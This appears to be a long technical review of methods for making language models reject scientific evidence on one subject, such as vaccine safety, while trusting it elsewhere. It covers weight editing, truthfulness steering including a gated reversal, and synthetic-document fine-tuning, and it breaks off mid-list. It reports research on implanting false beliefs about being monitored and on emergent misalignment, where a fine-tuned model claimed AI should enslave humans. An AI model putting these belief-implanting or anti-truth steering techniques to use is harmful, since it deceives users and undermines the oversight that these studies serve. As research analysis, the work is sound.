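# Training language models to set aside scientific evidence in one domain while relying on it in others

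## What the task requires and why scientific evidence is hard to separate by subject

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they treat as fact from their training text, much of which reports scientific research or repeats its results. Developers can change what a trained model treats as fact by rewriting parts of the model directly or by training it further on chosen material. Researchers call any such method knowledge editing. Much of their work has dealt with single facts, such as the city in which a building stands. It is harder to make a model set aside an established body of research on one subject while still relying on research on everything else.

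Suppose a developer wants a model to reject the studies showing that childhood vaccines are safe, but to keep relying on the same medical journals, kinds of clinical trial and statistical methods when a user asks about heart disease. Vaccine safety is the target domain, the subject on which the model should set the evidence aside. If training on vaccine safety also makes the model doubt trials of blood-pressure drugs, that is spillover, a change the training causes outside the target domain. Selectivity is the degree to which a change is confined to the target domain.

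Few developers would want that particular model, but the general ability has its uses. Safety researchers sometimes want to give a model a false belief about its own situation, such as how closely its operators watch it, to see whether it misbehaves. Others want to limit a model's dangerous knowledge, for instance by giving it wrong ideas about how to grow a pathogen, so that it is less useful to someone planning an attack but still knows the rest of biology. The ability could also be misused. A government might want a chatbot that rejects climate research, and a food company might want one that plays down studies of its own product. Much the same methods would work for all of these purposes.

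### Saying, believing and withholding judgement

In the least demanding version of the task, a developer trains the model only to say that vaccines are unsafe. This may change only the model's answer to that question, and it may still draw up the standard vaccination schedule when a clinic asks for one.

Getting the model to believe the claim is a bigger change. The false view would then affect its other answers: the model would leave doses out of the schedule, expect more illness among vaccinated children in a set of health records, and maintain its view when a user argued back. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, contrast this with "mere parroting" and use the term belief depth for how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training.

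A developer may also want neither of these, and instead ask the model to treat vaccine safety as an open question and not draw on the published studies. This request is the hardest to specify, because rejecting a body of evidence doesn't determine what should replace it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats knowledge editing as a case of an old philosophical problem, how a rational agent should revise its beliefs, and illustrates the difficulty with an example. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several places he or she might live instead, and little reason to pick one over another. A model without the vaccine studies faces a similar choice, since vaccines might be dangerous, harmless but untested, or safe only for some children.

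A language model can also express doubt in two ways. It can give the answer "safe" a probability of 80%, or it can give a probability of nearly 100% to a sentence saying that it is 80% sure. Hase and colleagues point out that editing one of these may leave the other unchanged, and that nobody knows which reflects the model's real confidence. Training a model to add "the evidence is unclear" to every answer about vaccines could therefore leave the probabilities of the answers themselves unchanged.

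Whether the model must believe the false claim or only state it depends on the purpose. A safety test requires belief because the experimenter is observing what the model does with the claim, while a propagandist may only need the model to state it.

### Training, and what belief can mean for a model

A language model computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model rates "Louisiana" as likely and "banana" as very unlikely. The procedure does not directly reward truth, but Herrmann and Levinstein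 argue that a model may track truth anyway because doing so helps it predict text. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that track the truth some of the time.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it is also a common way to train a model to express a false view. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and only the text it receives changes between conversations. That text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the user seldom sees. A system prompt can instruct a model to deny that vaccines are safe without changing its weights.

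As a language model processes text, each stage of its calculation produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a truth probe, to predict from recorded activations whether the model represents a statement as true.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Here, "belief" means only a consistent tendency to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true, and implies nothing about inner experience. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a similar definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

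Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's different answers about the same case. They used three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each setting, they gave a range of models 16 different requests about each of 500 cases, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number per case, the supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put the remaining answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, while weaker models did much worse. So for strong models it makes sense to speak of changing a belief as distinct from changing an answer, though the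 study covered only beliefs the models had formed in the ordinary way, not beliefs implanted by an experimenter.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that a rephrased sentence gets the same verdict and its negation gets the opposite one. It should be uniform, taking the same form across subjects. And the model should use it when producing text.

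The standard of accuracy can be especially misleading for this task. Researchers build truth probes from sentences whose truth is settled, and in those sentences truth coincides with other properties, including, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, acceptance by the scientific community. Confusing truth with acceptance usually does little harm. But a model that had really dropped the vaccine research should treat "vaccines are safe" as false and "most scientists accept that vaccines are safe" as true. A probe that had learned to detect acceptance would still classify "vaccines are safe" as true, so it would not detect the change.

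If a model's internal marker for truth is the same on every subject, a developer has no separate marker for truth about vaccines to turn down. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports both general and specialised markers. Its domains are kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and ethics, so the finding does not show that a model has a separate marker for immunology. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the markers also change with the kind of task, the stage of the calculation and the instructions in the prompt.

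It is also unclear whose belief an edit changes. Hase and colleagues discuss the view that a model, because its pretraining text comes from many authors, is less like a person with opinions than a simulator of many people. If so, an edit might change one of the characters the model can play and leave the others unchanged. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, which makes it hard for an experimenter to tell a changed belief from a performance or a deliberate attempt to mislead.

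### Claims share premises

Scientific conclusions rest on premises that other conclusions also need. Geologists date a rock by measuring how much of a radioactive element in it has decayed and using the known decay rate to calculate its age. Nuclear engineers and hospital radiologists rely on the same theory of decay. A language model that rejects the dates must also reject at least one of the decay rates, the chemistry of the measurement, or the assumption that nothing leaked into or out of the rock. If it explains the dates by faster decay in the past, it must also explain where the extra heat from that decay went. Climate models also share premises with other work. They use the fluid dynamics of weather forecasting and the absorption of infrared light by carbon dioxide, which any well-equipped laboratory can measure.

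Vaccine safety research overlaps with other fields less in its physics than in its methods. Researchers use the same statistics to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children as they use to compare patients on a heart drug with patients on a placebo.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine concluded from cases like these that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with its background assumptions, so a person can keep any belief by adjusting enough of the others. By this argument, it is always logically possible to make an exception for one subject. The difficulty is how many other beliefs have to change, which depends on how central the rejected claim is. Hase and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that comes to believe the moon is made of cheese. It is then unclear, for instance, whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese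 and the public was told it was rock. Nobody can say what a correct edit would look like because the consequences can't be listed.

Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They wrote a detailed description of the imagined world, partly to settle questions such as whether the Earth's year would change length. After training, the model applied the false law when estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This would count as a success for a developer who wanted deep belief, but as a leak for one who wanted a contained change. A developer therefore has to decide beforehand which consequences belong to the target domain.

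All this assumes that a model draws the consequences of what it believes, which models do imperfectly. Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on artificial text in which they controlled how facts were related. For example, a person who studied at a school of architecture was likely to be an architect. They then edited facts in the model and compared it with an ideal reasoner that had the same information. The edited model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal reasoner's. A false claim may thus stay inside its domain simply because the model believes it shallowly and fails to infer what follows from it.

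### Trust in a source covers every subject

The other difficulty, which would remain even if no two sciences shared a premise, is that people judge a claim partly by its source and also judge the source by its claims. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers about claims such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, which some heard from a specialist nurse and others from a drug addict. Unexpected claims lowered the volunteers' trust in the source. One of the formal models behind the study, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, treats a source as either reliable or no better than a coin toss.

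A small calculation in the same spirit shows what this means for a journal. It is an illustration only, and not a model of how training works. Suppose that 95% of the reports in a reliable journal are true, and 50% of those in an unreliable one. A reader is 90% sure that a given journal is reliable, and so expects 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905 of its reports to be true. Then the reader comes to regard one report, on vaccines, as false. A reliable journal prints a false report with probability 0.05 and an unreliable one with probability 0.5, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the journal is reliable becomes

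0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47.

The journal's reports on heart disease suffer along with the rest. Their expected accuracy drops from 0.905 to about 0.71, although the reader has learned nothing about hearts. Further false reports soon finish the job:

| Vaccine reports taken as false | Probability that the journal is reliable | Expected accuracy of its other reports |
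|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.504 |
| 5 | 0.00009 | 0.500 |

True reports restore trust slowly. Each false report divides the odds in the journal's favour by ten and each true one multiplies them by only 1.9, so it takes four true reports to make up for one false one. A reader who had independently checked several hundred of the heart papers would keep trusting the journal after five bad vaccine papers. But that reader would also consider its next vaccine paper 95% likely to be true, and would have no reason to set it aside.

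The reader can avoid this by estimating the journal's reliability separately for each subject. Five false reports then destroy the reader's confidence in the journal on vaccines, while confidence in it on heart disease stays at 0.9 and its expected accuracy there stays at 0.905. But the reader must then believe that the same editors, referees and statistical checks produce sound papers on one subject and papers that are right only half the time on another, and nothing else the reader knows explains the difference.

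Whether a reader will accept that reliability varies by subject depends on what else the reader sees. Say the reader starts out 10% confident that it varies and 90% confident that it is the same for all subjects. Five false vaccine reports do not raise the 10%, because they are equally likely either way, and trust in heart reports falls from 0.9 to 0.09. If the reader also sees five heart reports known to be true, the 10% rises to about 71% and trust in heart reports recovers. In this toy setting, at least, false reports about one subject lower trust selectively only when the reader also sees true reports about another.

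People often have a reason to trust a source on some subjects and not others. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, argue that a single reliability score for each source is too crude, at least in politics. A politician who has defended a series of failed party policies will also praise one that worked, and will be right about it. Listeners therefore track bias, which makes a source untrustworthy on some claims but still usable on others. People can see scientific journals as biased too. Young and de-Wit cite a study in which Republicans thought *Nature* more biased after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020.

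A developer could supply a reason of this sort by training the model to accept that vaccine makers have bought the journals. But some of the same companies sell heart drugs, so a reason strong enough to justify setting aside the vaccine evidence would also cast doubt on evidence about heart drugs. Knowledge editing has tended to supply no reason at all. Hase and colleagues observe that the standard datasets give neither a source nor any evidence for a new fact such as "The Space Needle is in London." The extent to which language models track the sources of their information is an empirical question, and the early evidence that Hase and colleagues report is mixed. Fine-tuned models sometimes learn more from data that has proved informative, but models often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness.

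### Emergent misalignment

Spillover can affect a model's behavior as well as its beliefs. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Broad misbehavior that follows fine-tuning on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the change must appear outside the training domain and must not be merely a loss of ability, so a model that learns to give bad medical advice does not qualify just by giving more bad medical advice.

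It is still unclear why such narrow training has such broad effects, and the spread may be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor features of the data, including the length of the answers. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no strong runs that learned the narrow task just as well while behaving better elsewhere.

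In one control in the experiment by Betley and colleagues, the users in the training data asked for insecure code openly, for instance for teaching purposes, and training on the same code did not produce similar misconduct. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns the intent implied by the examples and carries it into other tasks. If so, a thousand wrong answers about vaccines could teach a model different things depending on whether they read as honest mistakes or as an assistant misleading people.

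## Editing single facts and steering truthfulness inside the network

Developers with access to a model's internals can change how it treats facts without training it on new documents. They can edit a few of its weights so that it gives a different answer about one subject, or they can steer it by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, which leaves the weights unchanged. Neither method works well for a developer who wants a model to set aside vaccine research and nothing else, because a weight edit covers only one statement at a time and steering away from truth affects every subject.

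### Rewriting one fact with ROME

To edit a fact in the weights, researchers first need to know where it is stored. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They ran it again after adding random noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one activation to its original value, to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in the middle of the network, at the end of the subject's name, recovered as much as 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers,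 which process each word or piece of a word separately.

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one of these layers as a lookup table. A vector that represents the subject goes in as the key, and a vector that carries what the model knows about the subject comes out as the value. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of V are the values, the layer's weight matrix W satisfies WK ≈ V. To make a chosen key k return a new value v, ROME replaces W with

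Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here v − Wk is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value the layer now returns, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix C = KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, records the directions that keys commonly take. Dividing by C shifts the change toward less common directions, where it disturbs other facts less. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column times a single row.

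Slocum and colleagues give the example of a false edit to "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F", with 450F as the new answer. ROME would make this edit in three steps:

1. Find the key. The developer runs the phrase "the optimal temperature for cake baking" through the model after each of 50 short random openings, and averages the vectors that reach the chosen layer's weight matrix at the last piece of the phrase.
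2. Find the value. A search looks for an output vector that makes "450F" the likely next words. It also penalises any change in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the model's general idea of the subject survives. That test sentence suits a person or a building better than a baking temperature.
3. Insert the pair, using the formula above.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of about 22,000 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. After single edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of rephrasings. It gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time for similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements lowered that rate to 40.4%.

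One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie "was known for inventing the first vaccine", which it had not been taught. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. So a single edit can be quite selective, but the model makes up related details.

ROME edits also work in only one direction. Editing the fact "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

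### Protecting other facts with AlphaEdit

ROME makes one edit at a time, while MEMIT, a later method from the same group, makes thousands at once by spreading the changes over several layers. Each edit shifts other outputs a little, and over many edits the model may forget unrelated facts or stop writing coherent sentences. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in *AlphaEdit* by restricting the directions in which the weights can change.

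They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. These are the facts to protect. From K₀ they compute a projection matrix P, which removes from any proposed change Δ the part that would affect those keys. The remaining change, ΔP, satisfies

ΔPK₀ = 0, and therefore (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the layer returns the same value as before for every protected key. Changes with this property make up the null space of K₀. Within it, AlphaEdit looks for the change that minimises

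‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The three terms make the new facts come out right, protect the earlier edits and keep the change small. In a real model hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the protected keys barely use it, which makes the protection approximate.

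A toy version of the cake edit shows what the restriction does and where it stops helping. Suppose a key has only two numbers and the value is a temperature in °F. The layer's weights are (400, −50) and the key for cake is (1, 1), so the layer returns 400 − 50 = 350. The edit has to add 100. Without C, a ROME-style change adds 50 to each weight, giving (450, 0). If bread, with the key (1, 0), is a protected fact, AlphaEdit may change only the second weight, which bread doesn't use. Without the term that keeps the change small, it adds all 100 to that weight, giving (400, 50).

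| Item | Key | Before | ROME-style edit | AlphaEdit, protecting bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | (1, 1) | 350 | 450 | 450 |
| Bread | (1, 0) | 400 | 450 | 400 |
| Muffins | (1, 0.8) | 360 | 450 | 440 |

AlphaEdit leaves the temperature for bread unchanged. The temperature for muffins changes nearly as much as the one for cake, because muffins are not on the protected list and their key is close to cake's. Adding muffins to the list would block the edit to cake, because the keys for bread and muffins together use both dimensions, so P would be zero and the layer's answer could not change. Real models have thousands of dimensions and far more room, but the facts that most resemble the target are still the hardest to protect. For a developer who wants to change a model's view of vaccines, these would include much of immunology.

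Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original answer 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% after the same number of MEMIT edits. But on questions about similar subjects, the share of cases in which the right answer had the higher probability fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee covers only the protected keys, and presumably does not fully cover these questions.

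### Ripple effects

Whether the baking temperature for muffins should also change depends on what the edit is supposed to mean. A baker who learned that cakes need 450°F might turn the oven up for muffins too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects". If the footballer Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, the league he plays in and his country of residence should change too. Some edits imply far more changes than others. Moving Rome to France would change the Colosseum's country, the city's language and much else.

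Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. One of their examples adds an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to the musician Prince:

| Test | What the model should now answer | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe | Yes |
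| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | Yes |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before | No |

Cohen and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, to models of the time. They scored only successful edits, and only questions that relied on facts the model could recall before the edit. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. The edits nearly always worked when a question used another name for the subject, but did much worse when the model had to draw an inference. With ROME on the open model GPT-J, logical generalisation succeeded in 53.8% of cases for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts attached to them, and vaccine safety is heavily discussed.

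The methods did no better at preserving facts that should not have changed. On GPT-2 XL, the three methods passed between 34% and 39% of the relation specificity tests. After learning a new fact about someone's sibling, a model would therefore usually get wrong other facts about that person that it had known before. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on Meta's LLaMA. The model kept its old answer in only about a fifth of them. In 45% it declined to answer, for instance by writing "unknown", and in the rest it produced a wrong answer or unrelated text.

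A possible reason is that the model connects facts differently from the way people do. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal space, which it argues differ from human understanding. An edit would then spread to whatever has a similar key, as in the muffin example, and might miss a consequence obvious to any reader.

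Telling the model to imagine the new fact worked better than editing its weights. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question, and this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the prompt stated the false fact, so weak reasoning can't explain all the failures after weight editing.

### Later tests under harder conditions

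The results from 2022 to 2024 come from older models and from tests that later work found too generous. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual way of scoring edits with one meant to reflect real use. On QAEdit, a set of question-and-answer edits, ROME's success rate was 95.5% by the usual test and 58.5% by the realistic one. MEMIT fell from 92.9% to 55.2% and MEND from 94.2% to 33.3%. Each edit was applied separately to a fresh copy of the model, so accumulated damage from earlier edits can't explain the drop.

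*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores after 2,000 edits, then tested it with more. After 5,000 edits, Llama3-8B preferred the new answer to the old one only 49% of the time, about chance, and preferred the right answer on similar subjects only 49.5% of the time. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.1, and it had become worse at identifying requests it should refuse. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may use up the free directions, but they could not explain why GPT-J did equally badly at 5,000 edits and then recovered almost completely by 10,000.

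The method's success also depends on the model's design. On a small Qwen model, 99.8% of edits succeeded with little damage to similar subjects, but fewer than half succeeded on Google's Gemma-2 and Microsoft's Phi-3. Gemma-2 rescales the edited layer's output before passing it on, which may break AlphaEdit's assumption that a change in the weights produces a proportional change in that output.

The edited models' free text was often incoherent even after 2,000 edits, when the standard scores were excellent. Those scores compare the probabilities of two short answers, so they can miss such damage. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused it.

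Researchers have studied ripple effects less in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reran RippleEdits with 100 edits and included LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 for comparison. The scores are fragile because the benchmark counts only the edits that succeeded, which ranged from 18 to 99 depending on the model and method. A method that succeeds on a few easy edits can therefore look better than one that succeeds on nearly all of them. The same caution applies to the original RippleEdits results.

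### Why a body of research is not a list of swaps

A weight edit needs a subject, an old answer and a new answer. The cake temperature fits this form, but a typical finding about vaccines doesn't. Researchers might report that, in a large group of children, those who had a vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who hadn't, after allowing for age and family history. This finding compares two groups, depends on conditions and has a margin of error, and it has no single word to replace. Meng and colleagues tested links between a named subject and a property, and note that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

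Slocum and colleagues wanted to compare AlphaEdit with other methods on false claims several paragraphs long. They broke each one into single-sentence claims and had another language model rewrite each sentence as a subject with an old and a new answer. The edited models often learned one aspect of the long claim without forming a coherent belief.

Such a list leaves out the connections between the claims. A developer could edit a model so that it outputs the claim that a vaccine causes autism, and the model might still accurately describe the studies that found no link. To make it dismiss those studies, the developer would have to edit the information it stores about each of them, or about the journals and methods behind them. Heart research relies on those same journals and methods. If the developer only wants the model to withhold judgement, there is also no new answer to write in.

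The number of edits would also be a problem. In RippleEdits, an average edit comes with roughly 15 to 21 questions about related facts that ought to change, all within two steps of the original fact. As a rough illustration, suppose each conclusion of vaccine research needed 15 companion edits to make the model's other answers consistent. Changing about 315 conclusions would then take about 5,000 edits, the number at which AlphaEdit broke down in tests by Suresh and Hariharan. Statements in the reverse direction would need additional edits.

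### Pushing a model towards truth

Steering avoids the list altogether, because it works on truthfulness in general. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from the observation that models often give wrong answers even when their activations contain the right one. In LLaMA-7B, a classifier reading the activations could tell true answers from false ones far more accurately than the model answered the questions itself, with a gap of about 40 percentage points. Li and colleagues tried to close this gap as follows:

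1. They took TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and paired each question with true and false answers.
2. They ran every pair through the model and recorded the output of each attention head at the last word. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, and a model of this size has about a thousand.
3. For each head they trained a truth probe. Most heads did little better than chance, while the best one reached 83.3%. They selected the 48 best.
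4. In each selected head they computed the average output for true answers and for false answers. The direction from the false average to the true one became that head's truthful direction.
5. While the model wrote an answer, they shifted the output of those heads in the truthful direction at every word.

For a selected head with output x, the shift is

x′ = x + ασθ,

where θ is the truthful direction, σ is how much the head's outputs normally vary along it, and α is a strength that the developer chooses. Li and colleagues settled on α = 15 for LLaMA-7B. With this setting, a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, it rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Steering was not the best option in every case. Showing LLaMA-7B some example questions with true answers raised the score to 49.5% without any steering,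 and doing both gave 51.4%.

Steering the model too strongly toward truthfulness makes it useless, since the safest way to avoid falsehood is to say nothing. As the steering strength α increased, the model answered "I have no comment" more often.

The truthful direction also worked on questions other than those used to find it. Scores improved in most of TruthfulQA's 38 categories, with no clear pattern. The same shift, without any adjustment, raised accuracy on three other sets of questions: from 46.6% to 51.3% on real Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. These gains are small, and the MMLU average could hide losses in some subjects, but the results suggest that the direction is not specific to one subject.

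*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves the choice of heads. A simple probe can miss a head if no straight line separates its outputs for true and false answers. REAL trains a small network for each head, which compresses the head's output into eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32 and learns to give true and false answers different symbols. Two more small models then learn which sequences of symbols are typical of true answers and which of false ones. A head scores highly if comparing these two models reliably ranks true answers above false ones, and REAL steers higher-scoring heads more strongly.

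Zhan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 20% over inference-time intervention (ITI), the method of Li and colleagues. The gain is easier to judge next to the results without steering. These are the percentages of TruthfulQA questions on which four of the models gave the true answer the highest probability:

| Model | No steering | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
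| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

ITI made the two newer models perform worse, which accounts for much of REAL's advantage on them. REAL's largest relative gain, 81.5% on the Qwen model, amounts to about four percentage points over no steering.

Zhan and colleagues chose REAL's heads on TruthfulQA and tested them on two other tasks. Llama2-7B-Chat's accuracy rose from 21.0% to 36.4% on questions that require chaining several facts together, and from 38.0% to 51.3% on puzzles about family relationships. These tasks test different kinds of reasoning, not different sciences, so the results provide little evidence about whether truth in immunology and truth in cardiology share a direction. The MMLU result from Li and colleagues is more relevant to that question.

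Another of REAL's experiments is more relevant to setting evidence aside. Zhan and colleagues gave Llama3-8B questions with a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training, and steered it towards either the passage or its memory. On one set of these questions, steering towards the passage raised the share of answers that followed it from 42.7% to 80.2%, and steering towards memory raised the share that matched memory from 26.6% to 49.3%. A developer could steer a model towards memory to make it give less weight to vaccine studies that a user pastes in, but it would also give less weight to pasted heart studies.

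### A truth dial set by the user

Developers can also let the user decide how accurate an answer should be. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the study behind reports of a "truth dial", does this with training and a line in the prompt instead of steering. The user asks for a biography and adds an instruction, such as to include only information the model considers 90% certain. Models tend to ignore such requests, so Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to follow them.

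They built the training data from the model's own answers. The model wrote biographies of 500 people, and GPT-4 split each one into separate facts. They asked the model whether each fact was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They then deleted facts one by one, starting with the lowest confidence, until the share of remaining facts that were correct according to Wikipedia reached a target. They repeated this for targets between 10% and 100%. From this data, the model learned to associate each target with an answer filtered to the matching strictness.

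On 183 new people, the percentage of biographies that met the target was:

| Target for correct facts | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

Training helped at strict settings, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed the user's target. A low setting lets the model include facts it is less sure of to give a fuller answer, but doesn't make it reject anything it knows. At 50%, a model that is confident vaccines are safe would still say so, perhaps with some doubtful details added.

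### Turning truthfulness down for one subject

A developer could in principle make a steered model less truthful everywhere by reversing the sign of the shift. Zhan and colleagues did this for other traits, and found that adding a vector strengthened traits such as an apparent survival instinct and subtracting it weakened them. Confining the reversal to vaccines is harder. Li and colleagues add the same vector whatever the question, and they point out that a developer can write it permanently into the model as a constant. The shift is therefore the same for a question about vaccines as for one about heart disease.

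If the truthful direction really is common to all subjects, the developer has to add a gate, a separate component that recognises the subject and switches the steering on. With h for an activation, v for the truthful direction and ε for the strength of the push, the steered activation would be

h′ = h + g(x)εv,

where the gate g(x) reads the prompt x and returns −1 if it concerns vaccines and 0 if it doesn't. All of the selectivity now depends on g. Suppose that one question in a hundred is about vaccines, and that the gate recognises 95% of these but also fires on 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 questions, it will fire on 95 about vaccines and 198 about something else, so two thirds of the questions on which it pushes the model away from the truth will lie outside the target domain. The mistakes would probably cluster in neighbouring subjects such as immunology. A question about the statistics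 of clinical trials might set the gate off or not, depending on whether its example happened to involve a vaccine.

Even a perfect gate would not give the model a particular false view. The truthful direction comes from the contrast between true answers and many different misconceptions, so steering against it could bring out any of them. The model might generate one answer in which a vaccine causes autism and another in which it contains a tracking device. It might also get the vaccine's name or dose wrong, which a developer seeking a coherent alternative view would not want.

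Several researchers have made steering depend on the prompt, though for other purposes. Zhan and colleagues review two such methods that aim to make models more truthful. LITO adjusts the steering strength as the model runs, and TruthFlow computes a new steering vector for each context. The closest method to a gate is conditional activation steering, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024 to make a model refuse only certain kinds of request. Gating refusals is easier than gating falsehoods, because a user who gets a refusal to a harmless question can see that something has gone wrong. If a vaccine gate fired by mistake on a question about blood pressure, the user would get a false answer that looked like any other.

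## Teaching false science with invented documents

A developer can also change a model through ordinary training on chosen documents, rather than by editing or steering its internals directly. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of documents that all assume a chosen claim is true, and the developer trains another model on them as if they were more pretraining text. The documents can include news stories, textbook passages and research papers, so SDF can teach a set of false findings along with the reasoning that connects them.

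In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the method and tried it on false claims ranging from news events to the law of gravity. Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply models came to believe such claims. Anthropic also uses the method in practice, training Claude on synthetic documents as one step in aligning it.

### Writing a false world

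To implant a claim, a developer works through these steps:

1. Describe a world in which the claim is true. This description, the "universe context", runs to several paragraphs and includes background, evidence and consequences.
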